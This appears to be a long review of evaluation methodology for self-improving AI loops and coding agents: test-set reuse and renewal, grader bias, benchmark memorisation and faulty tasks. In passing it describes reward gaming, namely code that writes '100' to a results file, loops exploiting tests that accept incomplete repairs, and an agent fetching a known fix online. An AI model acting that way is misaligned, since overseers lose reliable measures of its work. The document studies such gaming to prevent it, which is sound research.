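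*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a machine learning model. In one mode, the system hides the results from developers by accepting every version they submit and emailing the real verdict to an address they can't read. The developers therefore can't adapt the next version to the verdict, but they also don't know which of their changes worked.

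### What new tasks remove and what they leave

A new test set removes the advantage gained by adapting to the old one. The candidate that scored 20 out of 20 on coin-toss questions after the proposer read the log would average 10 on a new set. If the new tasks are also absent from the training data, they expose memorised answers, because a memorised fix for an old bug doesn't help with a new one.

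Choosing the best of several candidates on a new test set still inflates the winner's score. The developers would need another test set, or a statistical correction, to estimate the winner's true performance.

Repeated testing also remains a problem. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop with a held-out test that accepted any gain above zero. In one run, the loop made several real improvements, then kept promoting changes after the gains had run out. The last two promotions were no better than chance, and the final gain fell back to one point. A change could pass with seven newly correct answers and six newly wrong ones. A useless change that alters 13 answers has exactly a 50 per cent chance of passing, whether the questions are old or new. Only a stricter threshold would have stopped the last two promotions.

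New tasks don't prevent tampering, because a line of code that writes "100" to the results file works for any set of bugs. A grader that gives higher scores to confident explanations will also do so on new bugs. Renewing the tasks also leaves predictable test settings in place. Gallego argues that testing with a setting from a short public list measures how much of the list a model has learned, not whether its program works in general.

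### One larger set or several new ones

Developers who can write enough tasks for several test sets could instead pool them in one. Renggli and colleagues made an early version of this comparison. They used statistical bounds to calculate how many examples are needed to measure the accuracy of 32 successive models to within 5 points, with a 99.99 per cent chance that all 32 measurements are right. One reused set of 6,279 examples is enough if the developers learn only whether each model passed. Using a new set for each model would take about 2,500 examples per set, or 81,000 in total.

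The reused set does better because each pass/fail answer at most doubles the number of possible histories, which adds at most ln 2, or about 0.7, to a logarithm in the sample-size formula. Each new set has to be large enough to reach the full confidence level by itself.

Sun and colleagues leave renewed test sets to future work, but their formula for REUSE allows a similar comparison for promotions. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, uses the earlier example of round 50 after three promotions, with eight candidates per round, a permitted error of 5 per cent and 10 per cent disagreement between candidate and incumbent.

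Suppose the developers replace the 2,000 test tasks after every promotion. The current set has then produced only rejections, so there is only one possible history to allow for. The terms C(t − 1, p) and K^p drop out of the error budget, which becomes

δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × K ].

This is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a set that stays in use throughout. The table compares the smallest gains the test can reliably detect.

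| Arrangement | Tasks needed in total | Tasks per comparison | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of 2,000, reused throughout | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5.7 points |
| A new set of 2,000 after each promotion | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4.1 points |
| One set of 8,000, reused throughout | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2.9 points |

Renewal lowers the threshold from 5.7 to 4.1 points, but pooling the same 8,000 tasks lowers it to 2.9. Under this formula, pooling gives the lower threshold for any number of promotions. For the renewed sets, the logarithm in the formula is L = ln(2/δ). In a reused set, each promotion adds at most ln(tK) to this logarithm, and ln(tK) is always less than L. After p promotions, the pooled set has p + 1 times as many tasks as a renewed set, but its logarithm is less than (p + 1)L.

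The comparison assumes that the proposer learns only the promotion decisions. It also assumes that all 8,000 tasks come from the same range and are available at the start, which rules out tasks that don't exist yet, such as next month's bug reports. The detectable gains are approximations for large test sets.

The calculation counts the cost of obtaining tasks but not of running them. Over 50 rounds of eight candidates, the pooled set requires 3.2 million attempts, compared with 800,000 for sets of 2,000 tasks. If attempts are expensive and tasks are cheap, the renewed sets may be the better choice, because they detect smaller gains than the small reused set does with the same number of attempts.

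Richer feedback reverses the result even when attempts are cheap. If the proposer reads a log showing whether a candidate passed each of the 2,000 tasks, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible logs, so the error budget for later candidates would have to shrink by that factor. A later candidate that won all 200 of its disagreements with the incumbent would still fail, because a useless candidate could do the same with probability 1/2²⁰⁰, far above the limit. A larger set would not help, since 8,000 tasks would give 800 disagreements but 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible logs. New tasks would help, because all the proposer can learn about them from the old log is what is common to the whole range of tasks.

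This is a worst case, since a real proposer uses only a small part of a log. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) makes the same criticism of bounds that treat the developer as an opponent trying to overfit the hidden test. But a developer who has released full logs can't rely on the mathematical guarantee until they renew the test set.

Renewal is also the better choice when the tasks have leaked or the target has changed. If the model learned a public collection of bugs during training, 8,000 bugs from that collection are no better than 2,000. If customers have moved to a new programming language, a larger set of old bugs only measures more precisely how well the model handles the old one.

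### A fresh sample for every candidate

Lonkar's proposal goes further than replacing the set after each promotion. It requires new tasks for every candidate and also checks the grader:

1. Fix the candidate, the measures and the smallest gain that would be worth having.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on new tasks, and compare them with the ordinary grader.
3. Run both on a separate set of new tasks, and score them with the ordinary grader and a trusted reference, such as experts who don't know which version they are judging. This gives an estimate of how much the grader overstates the gain.
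4. Subtract this overstatement, and an allowance for chance in each of the two samples, from the measured gain.
5. Accept the candidate only if what remains is at least the smallest worthwhile gain.

For example, a candidate might appear 14 points better when the grader overstates its gain by 4 points. Subtracting those 4 points and allowances of 3 and 2 points for chance leaves a gain of 5 points, which just meets a minimum of 5. Abilities that must not decline get similar tests against a fixed earlier version. A candidate that passes must also meet fixed requirements, such as limits on its permissions, and then complete a trial on a small share of real work.

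Later tests get smaller shares of the error budget, as in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Here the jth test in the campaign gets a share proportional to 1/j², and the count never restarts.

The guarantee requires many observations. In Lonkar's example, with three measures and a candidate whose true gain is 10 points above the minimum, each measure needs 84,564 observations for the first candidate and 231,929 for the hundredth. By the same formula, 100 candidates would need about 20 million observations per measure. Four-fifths of these are for checking the grader, and each of those also requires the trusted reference. The numbers are this high partly because the bound allows for the largest possible variation between tasks. As an alternative, Lonkar mentions tighter bounds for versions that mostly agree.

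A simulation shows why the grader check matters. Each of 3,000 campaigns tested ten candidates, each with an even chance of being harmful. Harmful candidates lowered true performance by 10 points, but the grader added 25 points to every candidate's gain, so the harmful ones seemed to gain 15. Without the grader check, the rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns, although it tested every candidate on fresh tasks. The result was the same with 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tasks per sample. By chance, about three of the 3,000 campaigns would contain no harmful candidate, so the rule probably accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign that had one.

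With the check, the rule accepted no harmful candidates. It rejected about a third of the good ones with 5,000 tasks per sample, but none with 20,000. The check failed completely in another simulation, where the grader overstated gains by 5 points on the calibration tasks and by 25 on the test tasks, so developers who add a new kind of task have to check the grader again. These simulations confirm what the arithmetic implies, and Lonkar acknowledges that nobody has yet tried the rule on a real agent.

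### Where new tasks come from

The simplest source of new test sets is a reserve. Developers collect 8,000 bugs at once, divide them at random into four batches and seal three of them. Random division makes the batches about equally difficult, but they still share the collection's quirks, such as dates written day first, and the loop can learn these from the batches it has already used. Similarly, if ten bugs come from one program, a proposer can apply much of what it learned from five of them to the others, so all ten should go in the same batch. Tasks in a reserve also get older, and the developers may later install a model that learned them during training.

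Tasks dated after the model's training avoid that problem for as long as the model stays the same. For the coding agent, these could be bug reports from the past month. But a recent bug is not always a new problem, because another program may have had the same fault years ago and the model may remember the repair. An agent with internet access can also look up a recent repair, as one of Xiaomi's models did by installing a newer release of pytest. Conversely, an agent whose general skill has improved may still fail on recent bugs if they involve software that appeared after the model's training.

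A program can generate almost unlimited variants with little effort by changing the names, numbers or sizes in existing tasks, or by assembling new tasks from templates. But a loop can learn the template and write code that solves everything the template can produce. This would be real progress only if customers' problems followed the same template. Gallego's kernels had special code for standard sizes, which is a reason to choose unusual values, but these leave the template unchanged. Changes to the structure of the tasks are harder to anticipate, but they also make mistakes in the answers more likely. If a language model writes the variants, they may reflect the same assumptions as candidates written by that model.

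People can also write new tasks after the candidate is final. This gives developers the most control over all three senses of freshness, but someone who has written three editions will probably put similar traps in the fourth, and a proposer that has read the old editions can prepare for them. Writers who know the candidate's weaknesses may aim at them or avoid them, so it is better if they don't know which version their tasks will test. Writers who ask a language model for ideas may get tasks that the model can already solve.

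The time needed to create new tasks varies widely. Renggli and colleagues estimated that two to four engineers could label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a day at two seconds per label, which is realistic for simple classification. But if it takes an hour to prepare a bug with a reliable set of tests, preparing 2,000 of them would take one person about a year.

New tasks also need reliable checks, whatever their source. Pu and colleagues describe TeSearch, a method that searches for small test suites that are good at detecting deliberate changes to a program. On the coding agent mini-swe-agent, its suites rejected 59.9 per cent of revisions that altered the program's behaviour, compared with 25.3 per cent for the project's own tests. They wrongly rejected 4.0 per cent of revisions that left the behaviour unchanged. About two in five of the altered programs still passed, so a new test set with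 such gaps could again let false repairs through.

### When to replace a set

Users of Renggli and colleagues' system state how many tests a set has to support, and the system calculates how many examples the set needs. It raises an alarm once the developers have used up those tests. The developers then supply a new set and can use the old one freely for development. This reuse is an important benefit of renewal, because the proposer can study every failure in the retired set without affecting the next test.

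The system can also require a new test set as soon as one model passes. Until then, every model has failed, so only one history of verdicts is possible. In the earlier example, a set of about 2,500 examples would allow up to 32 attempts. Two such sets use fewer examples in total than the single set of 6,279, but three use more. Replacing the set after each pass therefore suits a project where passes are rare.

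Developers should fix the replacement schedule before they see any results. If they replace the test set whenever a favourite candidate fails, they give it repeated attempts, and a useless candidate may eventually pass even if every set is fresh. Lonkar's rule that the count of tests never restarts prevents this, because each further attempt must meet a stricter limit.

Events outside the loop can also justify a new test set, for example a new language model, the publication of the test tasks or a change in what customers need. To detect a change in customers' needs, *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* suggests keeping one model fixed and scoring it on several test sets over time. If an unchanged coding agent repairs 64 per cent of January's bugs and 55 per cent of June's, the difference must come from the bugs, the grader or chance.

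### Comparing scores across editions

That difference also shows why scores from separate editions are not directly comparable. Suppose the incumbent scored 64 on the January edition but would score only 55 on the harder June edition. A candidate that scores 60 on the June edition is 5 points better than the incumbent, but comparing the two recorded scores makes it look 4 points worse. If the new edition were easier instead, a useless edit could look like an improvement.

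The remedy is to run both the incumbent and the candidate on the new tasks. This requires an extra run of the incumbent, but a lucky old score no longer blocks a better candidate. Pu and colleagues mention a benchmark, Trace Evolution Bench, that rescores unchanged agents with the same random seeds as the updated ones. If an unchanged agent's score also moves by 3 points, a 3-point gain for the updated agent is weak evidence of improvement.

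Measuring progress over many editions is harder because adding up the gains from successive comparisons also adds up their errors, and 5 points on a difficult edition may not represent the same improvement as 5 points on an easy one. Even on a single test set, the uncertainty accumulates quickly. In ten further runs of REUSE, the measured improvement averaged 6.4 points, but the lower bounds for each promotion added up to only 0.7. In the main experiment, the direct comparison with the starting system guaranteed much more of the gain. Developers should therefore keep the starting version working and run it on the latest edition, if the model it uses is still available.

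Lonkar's rule has a related problem when developers replace the fixed reference version that protects existing abilities. The rule requires a bridge test, which compares the new reference with the old one on fresh tasks and allows the new one to be worse by at most a stated tolerance. These tolerances add up, so with 1 point for each of four replacements and 2 points for the current candidate, the system could end up 6 points below the original reference. This limit holds only while all the tasks come from the same range, because otherwise the differences are not in the same units.

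Secret anchor tasks, a small group included in every edition, partly solve the problem of comparing a new version with an old one that can no longer run. Suppose the old version scored 64 per cent on the January edition and 62 per cent on its 200 anchors. The new version scores 60 per cent on a later edition but 70 per cent on the same anchors. The new version is probably better, and the later edition is probably harder. If the two versions disagree on 30 per cent of the anchors, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the 8-point advantage is reasonable but not conclusive evidence.

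Anchors carry the same risks as any reused test set. The proposer should never see their results separately, and those results should not decide promotions. Keeping the anchors secret is difficult if another company runs the language model, because every test sends the anchors to that company. Developers can check for a leak by running two versions on both the anchors and the new tasks. If the later version is 8 points ahead on the anchors but only 1 point ahead on new tasks of similar difficulty, and chance can't explain the difference, the anchors have probably leaked and need replacing too.

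## What newly built test sets have shown

Researchers can check whether an old test still gives accurate scores by building a new one in the same way and running the same systems on both. They have done this with photographs, school mathematics and software repairs. Scores usually fell on the new test, which may be because people had tuned their systems to the old tasks, because a model had learned the answers in training, or because the new tasks were harder or contained more faults.

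### New images for old classifiers

For almost a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same two test sets, the small images of CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt both test sets by taking new images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. They collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested published classifiers from the whole period on them.

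Classifiers were 3 to 15 points less accurate on a new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points less accurate on a new ImageNet test set, where the top classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The classifiers' rankings hardly changed.

Chance could explain only about one point of the ImageNet drop. To find out whether scores fell because classifiers had been tuned to the old test or because the new images were harder, Recht and colleagues compared older classifiers with newer ones, which had been through more rounds of tuning. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newer classifiers should have lost more on the new images, but they lost less. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

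However, a harder test can produce such a pattern by itself, because it leaves more room for improvement near the top. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If every image becomes harder by the same amount c, an accuracy of a becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − c), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The table applies this formula to their CIFAR-10 results with c = 0.45, chosen here to fit the scores.

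| CIFAR-10 classifier | Old test | New test | New score predicted by difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Cudaconvnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| Shake-shake | 97.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

A single uniform increase in difficulty reproduces every score to within half a point, so the newer classifiers show no sign of extra overfitting. For ImageNet, the same calculation with c = 0.34 predicts 72.9 per cent for the top classifier, which scored 72.2, and 43.0 per cent for the much older AlexNet, which scored 44.0. Differences this small could be chance, but they are also consistent with a point or two of overfitting.

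A second experiment showed how easily a test set's difficulty can change. Paid workers had looked at grids of candidate images and selected those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correctly labelled images from the same source, which differed in how often workers had selected the images. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version that matched the original selection rates, fell by 3.2 on a version with more frequently selected images, and rose by 2.1 on the version with the most frequently selected images.

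How a test is assembled can therefore change scores by 14 points. The experiment doesn't show what made the matched version harder, since its images had about the same selection rate as the originals. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse might have inflated every classifier's score by the same amount, which their comparison could not detect.

### Competitions and school arithmetic

Kaggle's machine learning competitions allow a cleaner comparison because the organisers hold back a second test set from the same source, so a drop in scores caused by reusing the public test set would be visible even if it affected every entry equally. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes how Roelofs and others studied about a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*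 (2025), the public ranking was also a very good guide to the ranking on the hidden data, although a competition could have thousands of teams.

Language models brought a new problem, because their training data can include the test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart. Yi-6B-Chat fell the most, by 8.0 points, from 43.7 per cent on GSM8k to 35.7 per cent on GSM1k. Gemma-7b fell by 4.3 points.

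Among eleven models with drops between 4.3 and 8.0 points, only one neighbouring pair changed places. Models that lost similar amounts would mostly keep their order anyway, so this is weak evidence about the full ranking. A model that lost nothing could have overtaken several of them. The drops alone also don't show whether the models had memorised old problems or the new ones were harder.

### Software repairs from after the models' training

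SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 repairs from popular open-source projects, so models may have seen both the bugs and the solutions. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built an automated system that keeps collecting newer repairs. They ran each model five times with the same simple agent. The table compares Verified with repairs from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New repairs |
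|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, both by margins within the measurement error. The drops are large, but they don't measure memorisation alone. People had screened the Verified tasks, whereas Badertdinov and colleagues accept that some of their automatically collected tasks may be impossible to solve from the description. If 40 per cent of the new tasks were impossible, every model would lose about 40 per cent of its score, and several models did lose close to that much.

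Comparing two sets of new repairs, one from January and one from March and April, avoids most of this problem because the same automated system collected both. Four of the models came out before 2025, so they could not have trained on either set. They scored an average of 1.9 points higher on the later set, which suggests that it was slightly easier. Nine other entries came from models released after 1 March, which might have trained on the January repairs. Their average score was about the same on both sets, so training on the January repairs may have raised their scores on that set by about 2 points. This estimate is rough, since individual scores have standard errors of around 1 point, but it is far smaller than DeepSeek's 18-point drop from Verified.

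Results on *SWE-bench-Live*, another regularly updated collection, are similar. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.20 per cent of Verified and 19.25 per cent of the new set under the same settings. It solved 22.96 per cent of new bugs from projects already in SWE-bench and 18.89 per cent of those from other projects. The paper interprets this difference as support for overfitting to the old projects, but with only 216 bugs in the first group, the difference is about 1.3 standard errors. Even in that group, the agent's score was about 20 percentage points below its score on Verified.

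The success rate showed no clear trend between early 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.7's training data apparently ended within this period, in November 2024, so bugs from before and after that date were about equally hard for it. Having a bug's repair somewhere in the training data may not help a model much. Verified could still be different, because people have copied and discussed its tasks much more than ordinary bug reports.

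In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their training cutoff (or release, if the cutoff was unknown) than on the full set, with the largest drop being 3.99 per cent. Because medical knowledge goes out of date, a model can fail on a recent case even if it hasn't memorised the old ones.

More recent SWE-rebench scores are much higher. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, a summary of the February 2026 results, gives 65.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on 57 new tasks. The increase since 2025 does not reflect progress alone, because the tasks changed. AI Productivity reports that the limit on the agents' steps and the examples they received also changed. It also treats a spread of nearly six points among the leading models as a clue to how some got their scores on older tests, but six points is about three of the 57 tasks, too few to support that conclusion.

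### Direct evidence of memory

A drop in scores on new tasks is indirect evidence of memorization, so some researchers test for it directly. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave two Claude models the text of a bug report, without the code or a list of files, and asked which files the repair would change.

The models named all the right files for 63 to 65 per cent of the Verified tasks, but for only 8 to 19 per cent of SWE-rebench tasks and 12 per cent of tasks from BeetleBox, another collection from popular projects. Part of the gap may come from repairs that involve more files, because naming all of them is harder. A fairer comparison is how often the models named at least one right file, which was about 72 per cent for Verified, 44 per cent for BeetleBox and 30 to 39 per cent for SWE-rebench. When the models also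 received a list of file names, the gap in naming at least one right file shrank to about 12 points or less between Verified and SWE-rebench, but was still 15 to 23 points between Verified and BeetleBox. The gap in naming every right file was still about 29 points or more for both. Memory of the Verified projects' file names could therefore explain part of the gap, and memory of specific repairs could explain some of the rest.

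For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns to find out what they remembered of the benchmark. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the exact repair. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced details of repairs that were not in their prompts. These examples prove that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but OpenAI does not estimate how much this raised their scores.

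*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured recitation more broadly by giving four base models a few solved examples from a benchmark and letting them continue writing. Base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Some of the four produced other test questions word for word, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1 per cent of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1 per cent of HumanEval and 0.8 per cent of GSM8K.

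The paper then counts every recited question as wrong, even if the model answered it correctly in the ordinary test. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last of the four models. This penalty exaggerates the effect of memory, since a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that ERNIE answered 92.4 per cent of the recited questions correctly and 86.5 per cent of the others. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the rates were 98.8 and 97.3 per cent. ERNIE may have partly memorised questions it did not recite, so the true benefit of memorisation could be larger than these gaps. But the new ranking results mostly from the penalty and doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest model.

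Changing an old task is another way to test whether a model relies on having seen it. The researchers reran MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0. The comparison can't establish how much harder the alterations made the tasks, because it includes no model known never to have seen the originals.

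The evidence about hidden rules is stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a report by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1's output included unpublished requirements from a benchmark's tests in 23.3 per cent of its attempts, while the earlier Kimi K3's never did. When the experimenters changed a task so that it contradicted such a rule, K3.1 still followed the old rule, which skill at solving the task would not explain.

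### Faulty tasks in old and new tests

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found both memorised answers, which raise scores, and tests that reject correct repairs, which lower them. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 tasks out of the 500 in the benchmark. The 59.4 per cent rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed.

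One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair with a different function name fails. Other tests check for features beyond those in the bug report. One bug report describes a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other errors that the original developer fixed at the same time.

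If none of the 82 tasks were solvable without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. A model can also pass a faulty test by remembering details from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the bug report did not. It had apparently learned about the parameter from the software's release notes.

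OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. This newer test showed fewer signs of memorisation, and no model reproduced a complete repair. But OpenAI later audited the test's 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Researchers working with AI agents judged 27.4 per cent of these tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1 per cent to be. Both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they would have missed faults in the others. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

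Some Pro tasks had the opposite fault and accepted incomplete repairs. This was the problem the engineers reported most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. A loop could exploit such tasks as the lookup tables did in the invented coding agent. Replacing Verified with Pro therefore reduced one problem but did not remove the others.

Automated collections can have the same faults. Both SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live check that a task's tests fail before the original repair and pass after it. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` passes this check because the original repair uses that name. Badertdinov and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether people would find a task's description clear. It was right 79 per cent of the time, but always choosing the most common label would have been right 80 per cent of the time, since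 329 of the 413 validation tasks had that label. Their model for judging the tests was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

### Correcting a private mathematics test

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps most of the problems in its FrontierMath test private, which makes memorisation less likely. Expert mathematicians write and review the problems, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time early on, it found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

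The corrected version came out in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42 per cent. The early review had greatly underestimated the error rate, perhaps because the reviewers shared the authors' assumptions or did not solve the problems fully.

Backlist's collection of Epoch's announcements, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, reports that scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch kept most of the old problems, so the correction, unlike a new test, mainly shows the effect of faulty questions and answers. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 per cent.

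Some corrections take much less work than others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026. In one, the grader was wrong, so Epoch could regrade the models' saved answers. In the other, the question was wrong, so Epoch had to ask the corrected question, which it did only for models that had scored above 10 per cent. A developer who saves every answer can fix a faulty grader without rerunning the systems, but must rerun both the incumbent and the candidate after fixing a faulty task.

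Correcting or renewing a test can therefore change scores in either direction. An agent's score may fall because the new tasks include more impossible ones, or rise because the old graders rejected correct work. Running a trusted solution and several deliberately wrong ones through each new test would catch some faults. Asking a second engineer to write a fix without seeing the first fix would also help, particularly in finding tests that only pass solutions matching one developer's choices.

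### What carries over to an automated loop

The old and new studies mostly measured different problems, so they disagree less than they seem to. In the image and Kaggle studies, people reused test scores to choose systems, but the systems did not normally train on the test examples. The language model studies found that models had memorised test questions and answers. Reusing a test to choose systems can be fairly harmless even if memorisation is common in language models.

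The image results are encouraging for loops that use a large test, reveal only total scores and make limited changes. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may have overfitted little because they mostly adopted clear improvements, as in the Ladder, or because their classifiers were similar. Many loops lack these protections, so a proposer can read the log of every failed task, write code for particular cases and make hundreds of proposals against a few dozen tasks. In Gallego's kernel searches, which ran for no more than 15 rounds, 30 per cent of the wins failed on a hidden setting.

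Automated tuning of a model's settings is a closer comparison, since a program repeatedly tests settings on the same validation data. Overtuning occurs when further search improves the validation score but leads to settings that do worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) checked such searches on separate test data and found some overtuning in about 40 per cent of runs. A loop that edits code has more ways to fit its test than these searches, which could change only a fixed list of settings.

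If a loop keeps its language model fixed, the incumbent and candidate have memorised the same test material, so much of the resulting score inflation cancels out when the loop compares them. It doesn't cancel if an edit makes the model use its memory more. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's output on 14.3 per cent of tasks when the model worked normally, and on 51.5 per cent when the researchers asked it to list its instructions and began its reasoning for it. A proposer that edits prompts could discover a similar trick and get its edit promoted without improving the agent's ability to solve new problems. A loop that trains the model could also make it memorise the test.

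None of these experiments compared a self-improvement loop whose test was renewed as it ran with the same loop on a fixed test, so they can't show how many false promotions renewal would prevent. A controlled trial would start both loops from the same agent, with the same proposer, computing budget and total number of tasks. One loop would have all the tasks from the start, while the other would receive them in batches. Each arrangement would need several runs, because a single lucky edit can change the rest of a run. Researchers would then compare every promoted version with its predecessor on a separate set of checked tasks that neither loop had seen.

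## What a claim of self-improvement has to show

A fair test of the final version can show that it is better than the version the loop started with. Many papers claim more, for example that the gains build on each other or that the system has become better at improving itself. Either claim can be false even when the final score is high. Chen and colleagues, whose census of self-improvement studies supplied several earlier cases, distinguish five claims and describe the evidence each one needs. The table applies these claims to the invented coding agent.

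| Claim | In the invented example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A better final system | The final agent repairs more customers' bugs than the starting agent | Both versions tested on tasks unused for selection, by an independent grader, with equal resources |
| Gains that accumulate | The agent is better after round 20 than after round 10, and better still after round 30 | Audits of the kept versions at rounds chosen in advance, on one fixed set of tasks |
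| Gains that recur | A second run of the loop also produces a better agent | At least two audited runs of the whole loop from the same start |
| A better proposer | The proposer from round 30 improves an agent more than the original proposer does | A swap test, in which both proposers start from the same agent with the same budget |
| Gains that compound | Each new proposer's advantage over the previous one grows | Repeated swap tests over a stated number of rounds, with the total cost |

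One claim can hold without the others. A loop may reliably end with a better agent even if some rounds make it worse. A proposer may improve while the agent's gains shrink because the agent is already near the maximum score. A loop whose proposer never changes can satisfy the first three claims, and many useful loops work this way.

### Whether gains last

A final average can hide losses along the way. If the coding agent learns to repair date bugs in round 5 and loses that skill in round 20, gains on other bugs may conceal the loss. Development scores can't replace audits during the run. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a loop for models that read electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, the error rate on the feedback data fell from 39.63 to 21.33 per cent, but the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38, and results on three of the benchmarks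 got worse in the last round.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual skills through such a process. Their agents traded in simulated markets and kept written memories or skills from one task to the next, while the language model stayed fixed. After each of five chances to update these notes, the researchers froze a copy and tested it on held-out episodes. A baseline agent went through the same tasks without keeping notes.

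Seven of the nine methods beat this baseline on new episodes similar to those they had learned from. Only three of the seven still beat it when the market information or the opponents changed. To test retention, the researchers gave agents two episodes of one kind and three of other kinds, then repeated the original test. On the benchmark's scale, the SkillOpt method's average loss was 0.5 larger than the baseline's, but the worst tenth of its losses averaged 5.2 more than the baseline's worst tenth. The agents also wrote notes that would have substantially improved held-out performance, but the methods often failed to select them.

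### Equal budgets, repeated runs and shuffled feedback

Suppose an audit shows that the coding agent's true performance rose from 60 to 70 per cent over 100 proposals. The agent is better, but the audit doesn't show why, or whether the gain justified the resources the loop used.

An equal-budget comparison measures what the same resources would have achieved without the loop. For example, the starting agent could attempt each bug several times and keep the best repair. Developers must state which resource they made equal, because two methods with the same number of proposals can use very different amounts of computation. Human work is also a resource. In the robotics experiment described earlier, people repaired the harness about twice for every skill change the loop accepted.

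To repeat a run, researchers restart the whole loop from the same initial agent and audit each result. Testing one final agent ten times measures the noise in that agent's score, but not how much the run that produced it depended on luck. In tests of MedForge-RSI, a loop for detecting fake medical images, with configurations fixed in advance, the best result from a single run often failed to recur with other random seeds. Two successful runs are still weak evidence, because a loop that works half the time will succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time.

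A run with shuffled feedback keeps the same proposer and budget but randomly reassigns the scores among the candidates. If audited performance rises almost as much as in the real run, the scores contributed little. The proposer may have learned some good edits in training. To measure luck alone, as in the useless-proposal model, developers need proposals that cannot improve performance.

### Why a rising curve cannot identify a better proposer

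A later proposer is better than an earlier one at improving a given system if its expected audited gain is larger when both start from that system with the same fixed budget. A loop that edits its own proposer rarely provides this comparison, because the system and the proposer change together.

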